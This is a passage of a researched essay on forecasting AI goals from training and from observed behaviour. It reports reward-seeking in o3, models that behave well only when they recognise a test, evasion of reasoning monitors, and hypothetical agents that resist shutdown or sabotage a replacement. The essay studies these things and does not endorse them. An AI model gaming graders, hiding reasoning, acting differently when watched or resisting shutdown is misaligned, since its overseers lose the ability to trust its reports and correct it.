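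### What breaks a tie

When several motives earn the same score in training, something other than the score determines which one the AI ends up with. In an early experiment that Kokotajlo describes, researchers trained a tiny neural network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right corner, then get the cheese" would have worked equally well in training. So would "get the cheese if it is in the top right corner, and otherwise avoid it", which the network didn't learn. Going to the corner was presumably easier to learn, but Kokotajlo regards predicting which goal a network will learn as more of an art than a science.

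The behavioural selection model treats these influences as a prior, by analogy with Bayesian reasoning. A motive's final probability depends on how likely it was to form in the first place as well as on how well it scores:

final probability ∝ prior × how strongly training selects for the motive

The forecaster then has to fill in the prior. People usually do this with arguments about simplicity, speed or counting.

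**Simplicity.** A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. One general motive, such as scoring highly, might need fewer parameters than a hundred narrow ones, so training might find it more easily. But a goal that is short in English may not be simple for the network. "Make paperclips" is two words, but an AI with that goal also has to store whatever lets it work out that scoring well today will lead to more paperclips later. The relevant measure is the simplicity of the goal and that reasoning combined, which nobody knows how to calculate for an AI that doesn't exist yet.

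If training favours quick answers, it should favour narrow habits most and schemers least. An AI with a narrow habit can act on it at once, while a reward-seeker has to work out what the grader will reward, and a schemer also has to remember why a high score serves its real goal. Simplicity, by contrast, seems to count against a large collection of habits. The speed argument is weaker if a schemer can save time by making "score well" a habit and thinking about its real goal only when something unusual happens. It might then lose that goal. If it only ever tried to score well during training, training might remove the parts it didn't use, and it would become a reward-seeker.

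**Counting.** An enormous number of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to score well in training, while there are only a few ways of seeking reward and only one motive to do what the developers intend. The argument concludes that an AI is quite likely to end up with one of these long-term goals, even if each is unlikely.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has answered all its training questions correctly and now faces ten new yes-or-no questions. It could answer them in 1,024 ways, all consistent with its training answers, and only one is completely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting them all right. But networks often do well on new questions, so counting possible answers is a poor way to predict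 what they learn.

The usual reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters, which are what training searches through, instead of patterns of answers. Many more settings produce a simple, regular pattern of answers than produce any particular erratic one, so counting settings should lead us to expect networks to learn.

This reply is right about networks, but it makes the counting argument much harder to use. The forecaster would need to know how many settings produce an AI with a long-term goal and how many produce one with narrow habits or the intended motive. Listing the goals people can think of doesn't provide these numbers, because a million different long-term goals might together take up fewer settings than a single way of seeking reward. As with lists of random goals, the answer depends on what one decides to count. Counting may still be a reason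 not to dismiss schemers, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

### Six hypotheses and three forecasters

Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast considers more possibilities and puts numbers on them. It concerns Agent-3, a fictional AI in the *AI 2027* scenario. Agent-3 does the work of a human research engineer ten times faster, and 200,000 copies of it run most of its company's research. Almost all of its training rewards success at tasks such as coding. A small part also scores its behaviour against the Spec, a written description of how it should act.

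Kokotajlo lists six hypotheses about the goals that such a system might have:

- Specified goals: it does what the Spec says, even where the developers meant something else.
- Intended goals: it does what the developers meant, even where the Spec says something else.
- An unintended version of either: it picks up some of the goals but not others, or interprets them in a convenient way.
- Reinforcement: it tries to score highly, or to do whatever would have scored highly if training were still going on.
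- Proxies: it pursues something that went along with high scores in training. This includes things that are useful for many goals, such as knowledge or resources, if it comes to value them for their own sake.
- Other goals: anything else.

The third hypothesis covers some subtle failures. If the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in the best interests of humanity, Agent-3 might sometimes stop to consider whether its work does so. It might even conclude that humanity would be better off if AI progressed more slowly. But this reflection would take time away from its tasks, and its overseers would probably treat the conclusion as a bug. Training would therefore push it towards believing that whatever its company wants is best for humanity, which would still follow the Spec in a sense, but not in the way anyone hoped.

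A score counter is one example of a proxy. Agent-3 might develop the goal of making scores go up if it learned to use a computer by playing thousands of video games. If someone later added a counter to its workplace chat program, it might neglect its work to increase the number.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely each hypothesis was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. They also considered two ways an AI might combine goals. In a weighted compromise, the AI always balances its goals against each other. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some situations and another in the rest, like the corporation that does disaster relief only when a disaster happens in front of it.

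| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified goals | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended goals | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because several hypotheses can be true together. An AI might follow the Spec when its instructions are explicit and seek a high score the rest of the time, which would make two of the six goals prominent. The first six rows add up to 260% for Kokotajlo and 250% for each of the others, so each of them expects, on average, about two and a half of the six goals to feature prominently. Readers can't tell from the table which single goal would dominate.

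The three forecasters had worked on the scenario together and had the same description of the imaginary system, but Kokotajlo thought reinforcement was ten times as likely to feature prominently as Larsen did. The average of the three estimates is 25%, which is fairly far from every estimate except Lifland's. Larsen was almost sure that some other goal would matter, while the other two thought it was an even bet. High confidence in "other goals" predicts very little, because that row includes everything from science fiction stereotypes to an objective morality that any intelligent mind would discover.

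People seem to disagree about whether an AI would aim at reinforcement because they weigh the same considerations differently. The main argument that it would is that an AI aiming at anything else would sometimes score less than it could have, and training would then push it towards aiming at the score. Kokotajlo replies that such occasions might be rare, and that training has a limited number of steps. He adds that an alert safety team could set traps that reward the AI for violating the Spec, and see whether it fell for them. He also points out that Agent-3 would do many things unlike anything in its training, where no score would have shaped its behaviour.

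The forecasters say they are extremely uncertain and that their numbers are guesses. They had to pick one story for the scenario, in which Agent-3 ends up with a badly distorted version of the Spec and its successor with proxies. The table shows the range of other outcomes they thought possible.

### Testing whether training produces reward-seekers

Researchers have since begun to test the reinforcement hypothesis. This is difficult because an AI that wants to please the grader acts the same as one that wants to please its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) got around this by changing what an AI believed about its grader.

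Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. One copy might learn that graders prefer double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while the other would learn the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and checked whether their quotation marks matched the graders' supposed preference or the users'.

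Both halves of the story are necessary. If an AI learns only that graders like double quotation marks, it might use them because it assumes that users like them too. Something like this happened in early experiments, when an AI trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents claiming that European law required a certain style of code. It decided that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

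To check the finished method, Højmark and colleagues trained three AIs, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each AI was trying to please. They also applied it to o3 and found that later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The results changed much less over training when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against European law.

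Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested a moral choice. The AI had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
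| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the AI also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Reading either set of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because both sets repeatedly mentioned honesty.

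In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make an AI more sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants. It doesn't show that o3 values a high score for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues point out, their measure doesn't distinguish an AI with that goal from one that wants to please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. In the behavioural selection model's terms, a reward-seeker and a schemer could get the same result. The finding also comes mainly from coding tasks, and from versions of o3 that had not gone through safety training.

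It may not hold for every AI either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (December 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open AI whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may require more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 had, or an AI with a clearer idea of what a grader is, but one failed replication isn't enough to tell which.

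The variety of training tasks may matter too. Suppose a company trains an AI on 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. With ten kinds, a habit that suits only one of them can be reinforced in 100 attempts. With 1,000 kinds, it can be reinforced in only one, but working out what the grader rewards could help in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely to begin with. If the same is true of real systems, developers who add variety to make an AI more widely capable could also make it more of a reward-seeker.

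*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make an AI's traits more or less common. The researchers checked it on real AIs in several training set-ups. Measurements like these could eventually replace some of the guesswork about how quickly one motive displaces another, but they would still leave open what a trait such as "tries to please the grader" means in a situation with no grader.

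### Goals absorbed from text

An AI is pretrained on a large amount of text before any of its behavior is scored. On one view, pretraining teaches the AI to imitate all kinds of authors and characters, and later training settles it into one of them. Its goals might then come from that character. Kokotajlo mentions the possibility that powerful AIs will take their goals from science fiction and other stereotypes about how powerful AIs behave. The forecast included this possibility under "other goals".

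In an early experiment, researchers trained AIs on documents claiming that AIs tend to cheat to get a high score. The AIs became more likely to cheat, even when their instructions told them not to. Højmark and colleagues designed their study to avoid this kind of risk. Their invented documents described only what graders and other people preferred, and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the AI under study might simply have copied the behaviour.

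So published predictions could affect the systems they are about. An AI trained on many confident forecasts that AIs will seek reward may learn that this is what AIs do, or it may learn a lot about graders that would be useful to a reward-seeker. Forecasts that describe AIs keeping their promises could instead make an AI more likely to keep its own. The size of such effects is hard to judge from these experiments, which used large sets of documents written to make a single point. In ordinary pretraining, forecasts about AI are a tiny part of the text, and much of the rest contradicts them. Kokotajlo treats it as an open question whether later reinforcement learning would remove the effect.

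### How much depends on the order of events

If early training strongly affects what an AI can learn later, a forecaster needs to know its whole training history, not only what the final scores reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents simple enough to train by the hundred. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross, and some then learned to find a second object. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes that each held two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They used 276 different pairs, including some shapes and a colour that no agent had seen in training.

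The agents had never been trained to make any particular choice in these mazes, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents that had learned two targets still valued features of the first one.

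Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history. In a simplified version of their method, an object's value is the sum of the values the agent places on its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both values equally until their sum reaches a fixed level, here 4.

| | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
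| After training on a red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already values a red cross at 2 because it is red, so training adds only 2 more, and half of that goes to crosses. After this stage, the agent values a black diamond 1 more than a black cross, even though it was most recently trained to find a cross. The method turns this difference into a probability, and predicts that an agent offered both will choose the diamond about 73% of the time if it goes to either. If the two stages had happened in the opposite order, the agent would have preferred the cross.

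The full method also allows for agents learning some features faster than others and confusing similar ones. It used the same 57 settings for all 298 agents, whose networks had 4.8 million parameters each. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. Rather surprisingly, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Order did matter, but it explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

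This is encouraging for predicting goals from training, but mazes are a very favourable case. The objects had a handful of features, and the agents all used the same kind of network and had at most two stages of training. Brown and Young could also fit their method to many similar agents before making predictions, which nobody can do for the first AI of a new kind.

Predictions about language models are much less accurate so far. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports on a contest to predict the side effects of training. A research group had trained AIs to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Contestants had to predict the results before the group published them. A score of 0 meant no better than guessing, and the highest possible score was 0.85. The winning entry, Quine, scored 0.36 but left 672 predictions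 blank. If those count as predictions of no change, its score falls to 0.28, behind a theory based on human psychology at 0.30. All the entries did better than chance, so the side effects of training aren't random, but even the best theories missed most of the pattern.

Proponents of the behavioural selection model concede that it would be of little use if the order of events in training mattered a great deal. For example, an AI might try a cheat early in training, get caught a few times, and never try anything like it again, even though a subtler version would have raised its score. A forecaster who looked only at which behaviour would score highest would expect the AI to cheat. To predict that it wouldn't, she would have to trace a long series of small changes, each dependent on the ones before.

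They also concede that the theory may fail for later systems. It assumes that developers will keep using a lot of computing power and relatively little detailed design, so that selection mostly shapes the motives. If AIs take over AI research, they could provide enough skilled labour to shape a new system's motives piece by piece, using methods that nobody has invented yet. The first superintelligence might well be built this way. In that case, studies of today's training would be better evidence about the motives of the AIs that designed it than about its own.

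## What observed behaviour reveals about an agent's goals

Once developers have built a system, they can watch what it does as well as reason about how they trained it. A company might put a new agent through thousands of tests, find that it always stops when an operator tells it to, and conclude that it will also stop in ordinary use, or that next year's version will. Both conclusions depend on why the agent stopped, which its behaviour may not reveal.

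### Two world models that fit the same data

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind start with a case that favours the observer. The agent always picks the decision it expects to bring the most utility. The observer knows what gives the agent utility and has seen how often each decision leads to each outcome. She can't see the agent's world model, which is the set of causes and effects it acts as if it believes in.

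An agent is grounded in an environment if the effects it expects from each decision match the decision's actual effects there. Thorough training should produce an agent that is close to grounded. In a new situation, the agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every world model that fits the data, some alternative is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one decision.

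One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients and B for all of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for one patient in three. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so a grounded AI that must give everyone the same treatment will choose B.

A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. B might seem an even safer bet, since it has always worked for people with good blood pressure. But perhaps those people had good blood pressure because they were fit, and the drug doesn't make anyone fit. The AI could hold either of two beliefs about the drug, and both fit all the data from training:

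| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, if the AI believes it helps B | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, if the AI believes it helps A | 80% | 40% |

Two AIs could have identical records and then act differently. An AI that believes the drug helps B will keep prescribing B, while one that believes it helps A will switch.

### When an observer can rule something out

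The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when someone holds part of the environment fixed, as the drug does with blood pressure. The idea is that the prediction must still hold even if everything the observer doesn't know counts against it.

The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, so every world model that fits the data makes the same predictions about them. B succeeds for all of these patients and A for half, which is 40% and 20% of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is good. In the worst case for B, it fails for all of them and A works for all of them. B's total success rate would then be 40% and A's would be 80%, so the observer can't rule out A.

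Suppose instead that 80% of patients had good blood pressure in training, and that the treatments worked equally well for such patients as before. B would then work for at least 80% of patients with the drug, and A for at most 40% + 20% = 60%. Every world model that fits the data would favour B, and the observer could be sure of the AI's choice. In this example, she can rule out A if

share of patients with good blood pressure in training × (1 + B's lead among them) > 1

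B's lead is 50 percentage points, so the share has to be more than two thirds. If the lead were only 5 points, the share would have to be more than 95%. Even if B always worked for these patients and A never did, the share would have to be more than half. Firm predictions are possible, then, when the new condition was already common in training and one decision was clearly better under it. People would most like this kind of guarantee for cases where an agent has a real opportunity to escape human control, but it is weakest there because such opportunities are presumably rare in training.

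Training in several environments helps. Suppose the new patients will all have good blood pressure and a low-salt diet, and only 20% of patients in ordinary training had both. If the AI has also trained in a hospital that puts everyone on the diet, and 80% of patients there have good blood pressure, that hospital's data may be enough to rule out A.

What we can predict also depends on how much everyone knows about the change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that blood pressure works differently in a new hospital, but not how, no amount of past behaviour lets us rule out any decision it might make. Telling the AI how common each level of blood pressure is among the new patients narrows the range of beliefs it could hold, but in their example not enough to predict its decision.

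Some beliefs never show up in behaviour. For example, a medical AI may have a belief about whether a woman would have done just as well under its care had she been a man. Any record of treatments and outcomes is consistent with the AI believing that its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, and with it believing that they are very unfair.

These worst-case results show that a contrary world model is possible, but not that it is likely. If a clinical trial had established that the second drug helps B, and the AI had read the trial, almost anyone would expect it to prescribe B. Uncertainty about an AI's world model may even shrink as AI improves, because a more capable system should have more accurate beliefs, and people can investigate the same facts. Its goals won't necessarily become easier to guess.

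So far the observer has known the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned its own idea of health and pursues that instead of the measure its developers recorded. Suppose that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the recorded measure are also healthy by the AI's. In the original example, the observer could conclude from the data that the AI would see B as at most 40 points worse than A. Now that limit rises to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, the data gives no guarantee, because the AI could see B as the full 100 points worse.

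### Bad players and players who want to lose

Suppose a chess player loses nearly every game. She could be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. To find out which, her opponent might leave a queen undefended. A bad player who wants to win would probably take it, while a good player who wants to lose would leave it. But neither move would settle the question. She might leave the queen because she didn't notice she could take it, or take it to hide that she wants to lose.

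Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They split an agent into a reward function, which measures how much it wants each thing, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's skills, biases and blind spots. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the agent wants.

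More tests can't fully determine an agent's goals. In every position of every game, a player who wants to win and always picks the best move for winning will make the same moves as one who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. This is because reversing both the planner and the reward function always leaves behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a theory by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the theory that a player wants to lose but always picks the worst way to do it is hardly more complicated than the theory that the player wants to win and always picks the best way. The first theory adds little more than two minus signs to the second, so its added complexity is little reason to reject it.

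Other absurd theories are simpler than the sensible one. One is that the losing chess player wants nothing and just makes these moves. Any theory has to reproduce her moves, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of them, and this theory is almost exactly as long as that description. The sensible theory is longer because it also has to separate what she wants from the ways she falls short, such as overlooking bishops and rushing when she is behind.

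This part of the argument is less secure than the proof about planners, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible theory is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Still, anyone who uses simplicity to pick out the sensible theory would have to explain why the right language favours it.

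A player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. If both theories predict the same moves in every game she will ever play, someone who wants to predict her next game doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters if her planning ability changes, for example because she takes lessons. She'll start winning if she wants to win, but go on losing if she wants to lose. Building a more capable version of an AI is something like giving it lessons, so a forecaster who wants to predict how the new version will behave needs to know which theory was right about the old one.

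### Wrong assumptions about rationality

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. They require an assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. Common assumptions are that the agent always makes the best choice, or that it is noisily rational, meaning it makes random mistakes but makes serious ones less often. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far an agent can depart from these assumptions before the method infers the wrong goal. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

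An observer can misjudge an agent's goals by treating a systematic mistake as a random one. In a standard version of noisy rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^value. If a chess player falls into the same trap nine times out of ten, the model implies that she values falling into it 2.2 units more than avoiding it, because e^2.2 is about 9. The model leaves out the possibility that she never sees the trap, so watching her fall into it another hundred times would only increase the observer's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

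An observer can also misread an agent's goals by misjudging how much it discounts delayed rewards. Suppose an agent takes $100 today instead of a prize in ten days. The observer assumes that the agent values things 1% less for each day it has to wait, and infers that the prize is worth less than about $111 to it. In fact the agent values things 20% less for each day's wait. It would pay $500 to have the prize immediately, but it turned the prize down because $500 in ten days was worth only about $54 to it. If someone later offers the agent a choice between $120 and the prize, both on the same day, the observer will wrongly predict that it will take the money.

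An AI that never gives up a small gain today for more influence next month may not want influence, or it may want influence but be impatient. A safety researcher who concludes from this behaviour that it doesn't want influence could therefore be wrong. If its developers then train it to carry out longer projects, which requires patience, it could start seeking influence without any change in what it wants.

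*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers two problems with inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and the observer can be wrong about how the agent plans. An observer who knows that several goals fit can at least list them and look for actions that would be bad under all of them. But if she is wrong about how the agent plans, the true goal may not be on her list.

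### Assuming that AI reasons like people

Everyone at a chess club would agree that a losing player is bad at chess, because they know that beginners lose a lot and that few people want to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Such assumptions could make it possible to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann think some of the assumptions might be fairly simple.

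An AI that learned from human writing may make some of the same mistakes as people, in which case the assumptions would partly carry over. The evidence for this is limited. In the contest to predict the side effects of training, a theory that drew on human psychology did better than chance but missed most of the pattern. It is also hard to judge which of a system's failures are mistakes when it can write excellent software and fail at something a child finds easy.

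Instead, one could treat an agent's biases as sensible shortcuts for the environment that shaped it, and infer its goals from them. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't. For AI, it would mean assuming that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. That may be true of some systems, but it is one of the main points forecasters disagree about.

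Knowing how developers trained a system still helps in inferring its goals. If they rewarded a chess program for winning millions of games, it would be implausible to explain its play as a failed attempt to lose. But training doesn't distinguish between motives that would have scored equally well, such as pleasing the grader and doing what the developers intended. The experiments on o3 distinguished between those two by changing what o3 believed about its grader, which works better than collecting more examples of the same behaviour.

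### Tests that an AI can recognise

Varied tests can rule out many ordinary theories about a system's goals, but only if the system behaves in tests as it does in real use. Evaluation awareness means that an AI recognises when someone is testing it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

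Passing tests can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if a system recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a system misbehaves 8% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, the chance that it passes 100 in a row is about 1 in 4,200, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that it misbehaves less often than 8% of the time. If it recognises 98% of tests, the chance is 85%, and developers learn almost nothing from a perfect record.

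*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety report that OpenAI published with those models in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that, unless something changes, future versions will always know when someone is testing them.

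An AI that often suspects a test during tests might also suspect one during ordinary work, so its suspicion during tests doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. If it can't, its good behaviour should continue in ordinary use, at least until it meets a situation that it is sure isn't a test. To know how much to discount the test results, developers would need to measure how often the AI suspects a test when there isn't one.

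Researchers can also make tests more like real use. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a round-up of research from 2026, replaying real users' conversations with a model measures misbehaviour more accurately. The round-up also reports that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work later score as safer on benchmarks, so publishing details of a test could make its later results less reliable. Replays also can't test how a model responds to opportunities that no user has ever offered it, which may include a chance to take over a data centre.

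### Looking inside the system

When two theories about an agent's goals predict the same behaviour, researchers may still be able to tell them apart by examining the agent's internal workings. For example, a good chess player who wants to lose and a bad player who wants to win may both play badly, but the good player has to notice the strong moves to avoid them, while the bad player might never consider them. Researchers who could read a chess program's internal evaluations could look for this difference, although they would still have to work out whether a high number meant good or bad for the program.

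*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to read a language model's internal state, which at each point in its work is a long list of numbers. The method trains one copy of the model to describe this list in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the list from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of the information in the list.

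Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings. This support matters because the training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true or readable.

Anthropic is relying more on such tools because a model's words may reveal less in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators have used the tools to study what models were "thinking" when the models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

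According to the same update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The change makes sense for catching problems in current models, but it makes interpretability less useful for long-range forecasts. A complete account of how a model works might let someone predict what it would do in conditions it had never encountered. A tool that reads the model's current thoughts can show that it suspects it is being tested, but is less likely to reveal a goal that would affect its behaviour only in a situation that hasn't arisen. The tool also can't be used on a successor that hasn't been built.

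### From one system to the next

Suppose the company's agent stopped in all 10,000 of its shutdown tests. The company might draw several conclusions, which need different assumptions:

| Conclusion | What the company also has to assume |
|---|---|
| This kind of training can produce an agent that passes these tests | Nothing more |
| The agent will stop in ordinary use | It can't tell ordinary use from a test, or would stop either way |
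| It will stop in a situation unlike any of the tests | Its beliefs and goals would favour stopping there too |
| Next year's more capable version will stop | The agent didn't stop merely because it saw no way to resist, and the new training will preserve its reasons for stopping |

Experiments can support some of these assumptions. The company could show the agent an easy way to resist. If the agent still stops, it is less likely to be stopping only because it lacks the ability to resist. The company could also train several generations of small models and check whether their reasons for stopping persist from one generation to the next. Neither experiment would cover a successor trained in a very different way.

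Evidence of bad behaviour has similar limits. If the agent resists shutdown even once, the company learns that this kind of training can produce resistance, and has a good reason to look for it in later versions. But to predict that later versions will resist, the company has to know why this one did. A more capable version may understand the instruction and stop if this agent resisted because it misunderstood, but may be harder to stop if this agent understood and wanted to finish its task.

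## What happens when every model under consideration is wrong

A company whose agent has resisted shutdown might consider two explanations, that the agent misunderstood the instruction or that it wanted to finish its task. If neither is true, running more tests to compare them may only make the company more confident in the one that fits the results better.

### Two wrong theories about a coin

Suppose a woman is tossing a fair coin, but has only two theories about it: that it lands heads 40% of the time, and that it lands heads 70% of the time. She starts with even odds and gets 50 heads in 100 tosses. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds after each toss by how much more likely the result was under one theory than under the other. A head multiplies the odds on the 40% theory by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and a tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, or 2. After 50 of each, the odds on the 40%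 theory are

(0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ × (0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 790 to 1

She is now more than 99.8% sure of something false, even though her calculations are correct. If she continues to 1,000 tosses and gets 500 heads, the odds will be about 10²⁹ to 1.

If the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, then under fairly mild conditions the posterior probabilities eventually concentrate on it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that if it isn't, they concentrate on whichever hypotheses are closest to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer sets of hypotheses.

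"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

For each possible observation x, p(x) is its real probability and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and large if it assigns low probabilities to things that happen often. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the 40% theory and 0.087 for the 70% theory. An average toss adds the difference, about 0.067, to the logarithm of the odds. A hundred tosses add about 6.7, and e^6.7 is roughly the 790 above.

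Two theories can also be equally close to the truth. If the woman's theories are 40% and 60%, each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. With 55 heads in 100 tosses she would favour the 60% theory by 58 to 1, and with 45 heads she would favour the 40% theory by the same odds. Berk showed that in cases like this the probabilities may never settle. She could become nearly certain of one theory, then of the other, and keep switching for as long as she tossed the coin.

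### A list of possible goals

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new AI wants either to please its grader or to do what its developers intend, but the AI is actually playing a character, a conscientious assistant from stories in its training text. Over thousands of office tasks, this character acts almost exactly like an AI that wants to do what its developers intend, so the evidence for that hypothesis becomes overwhelming.

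The hypothesis summarizes the AI's behavior in an office quite well, but it is only the best fit to the observations the forecaster happened to collect. If the developers then tell the AI that they are about to replace it, the character might beg or sabotage the replacement, because that is what happens in the stories. The forecaster would have learned almost nothing about this from the office tasks.

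Here one hypothesis is far ahead of its rival even though both are wrong, and the odds are the same as they would be if it were true. A careful observer therefore can't tell from the odds that the leading hypothesis is wrong. If the two fit the evidence equally well, she would at least know that she couldn't choose between them.

### Mixing, testing and holding back

One remedy is to mix the models instead of choosing between them. If the woman gave a fixed weight of two thirds to the 40% theory and one third to the 70% theory, she would predict heads with the correct probability of 50%. This works because one theory is too low and the other too high. It wouldn't help if both were too low, as the two models of shutdown were. The weights also can't come from Bayes' rule, which would soon move nearly all the weight to the 40% theory and bring her prediction back to about 40%.

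She could also test her favourite theory without comparing it to a rival. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time gives 50 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 3% of the time, and 500 or more in 1,000 tosses less than once in a billion times. If she saw 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she would know that the theory was false, even if she had nothing to replace it with. Testing an AI in the same way is worthwhile, but the AI that plays an assistant would pass every test set in an office.

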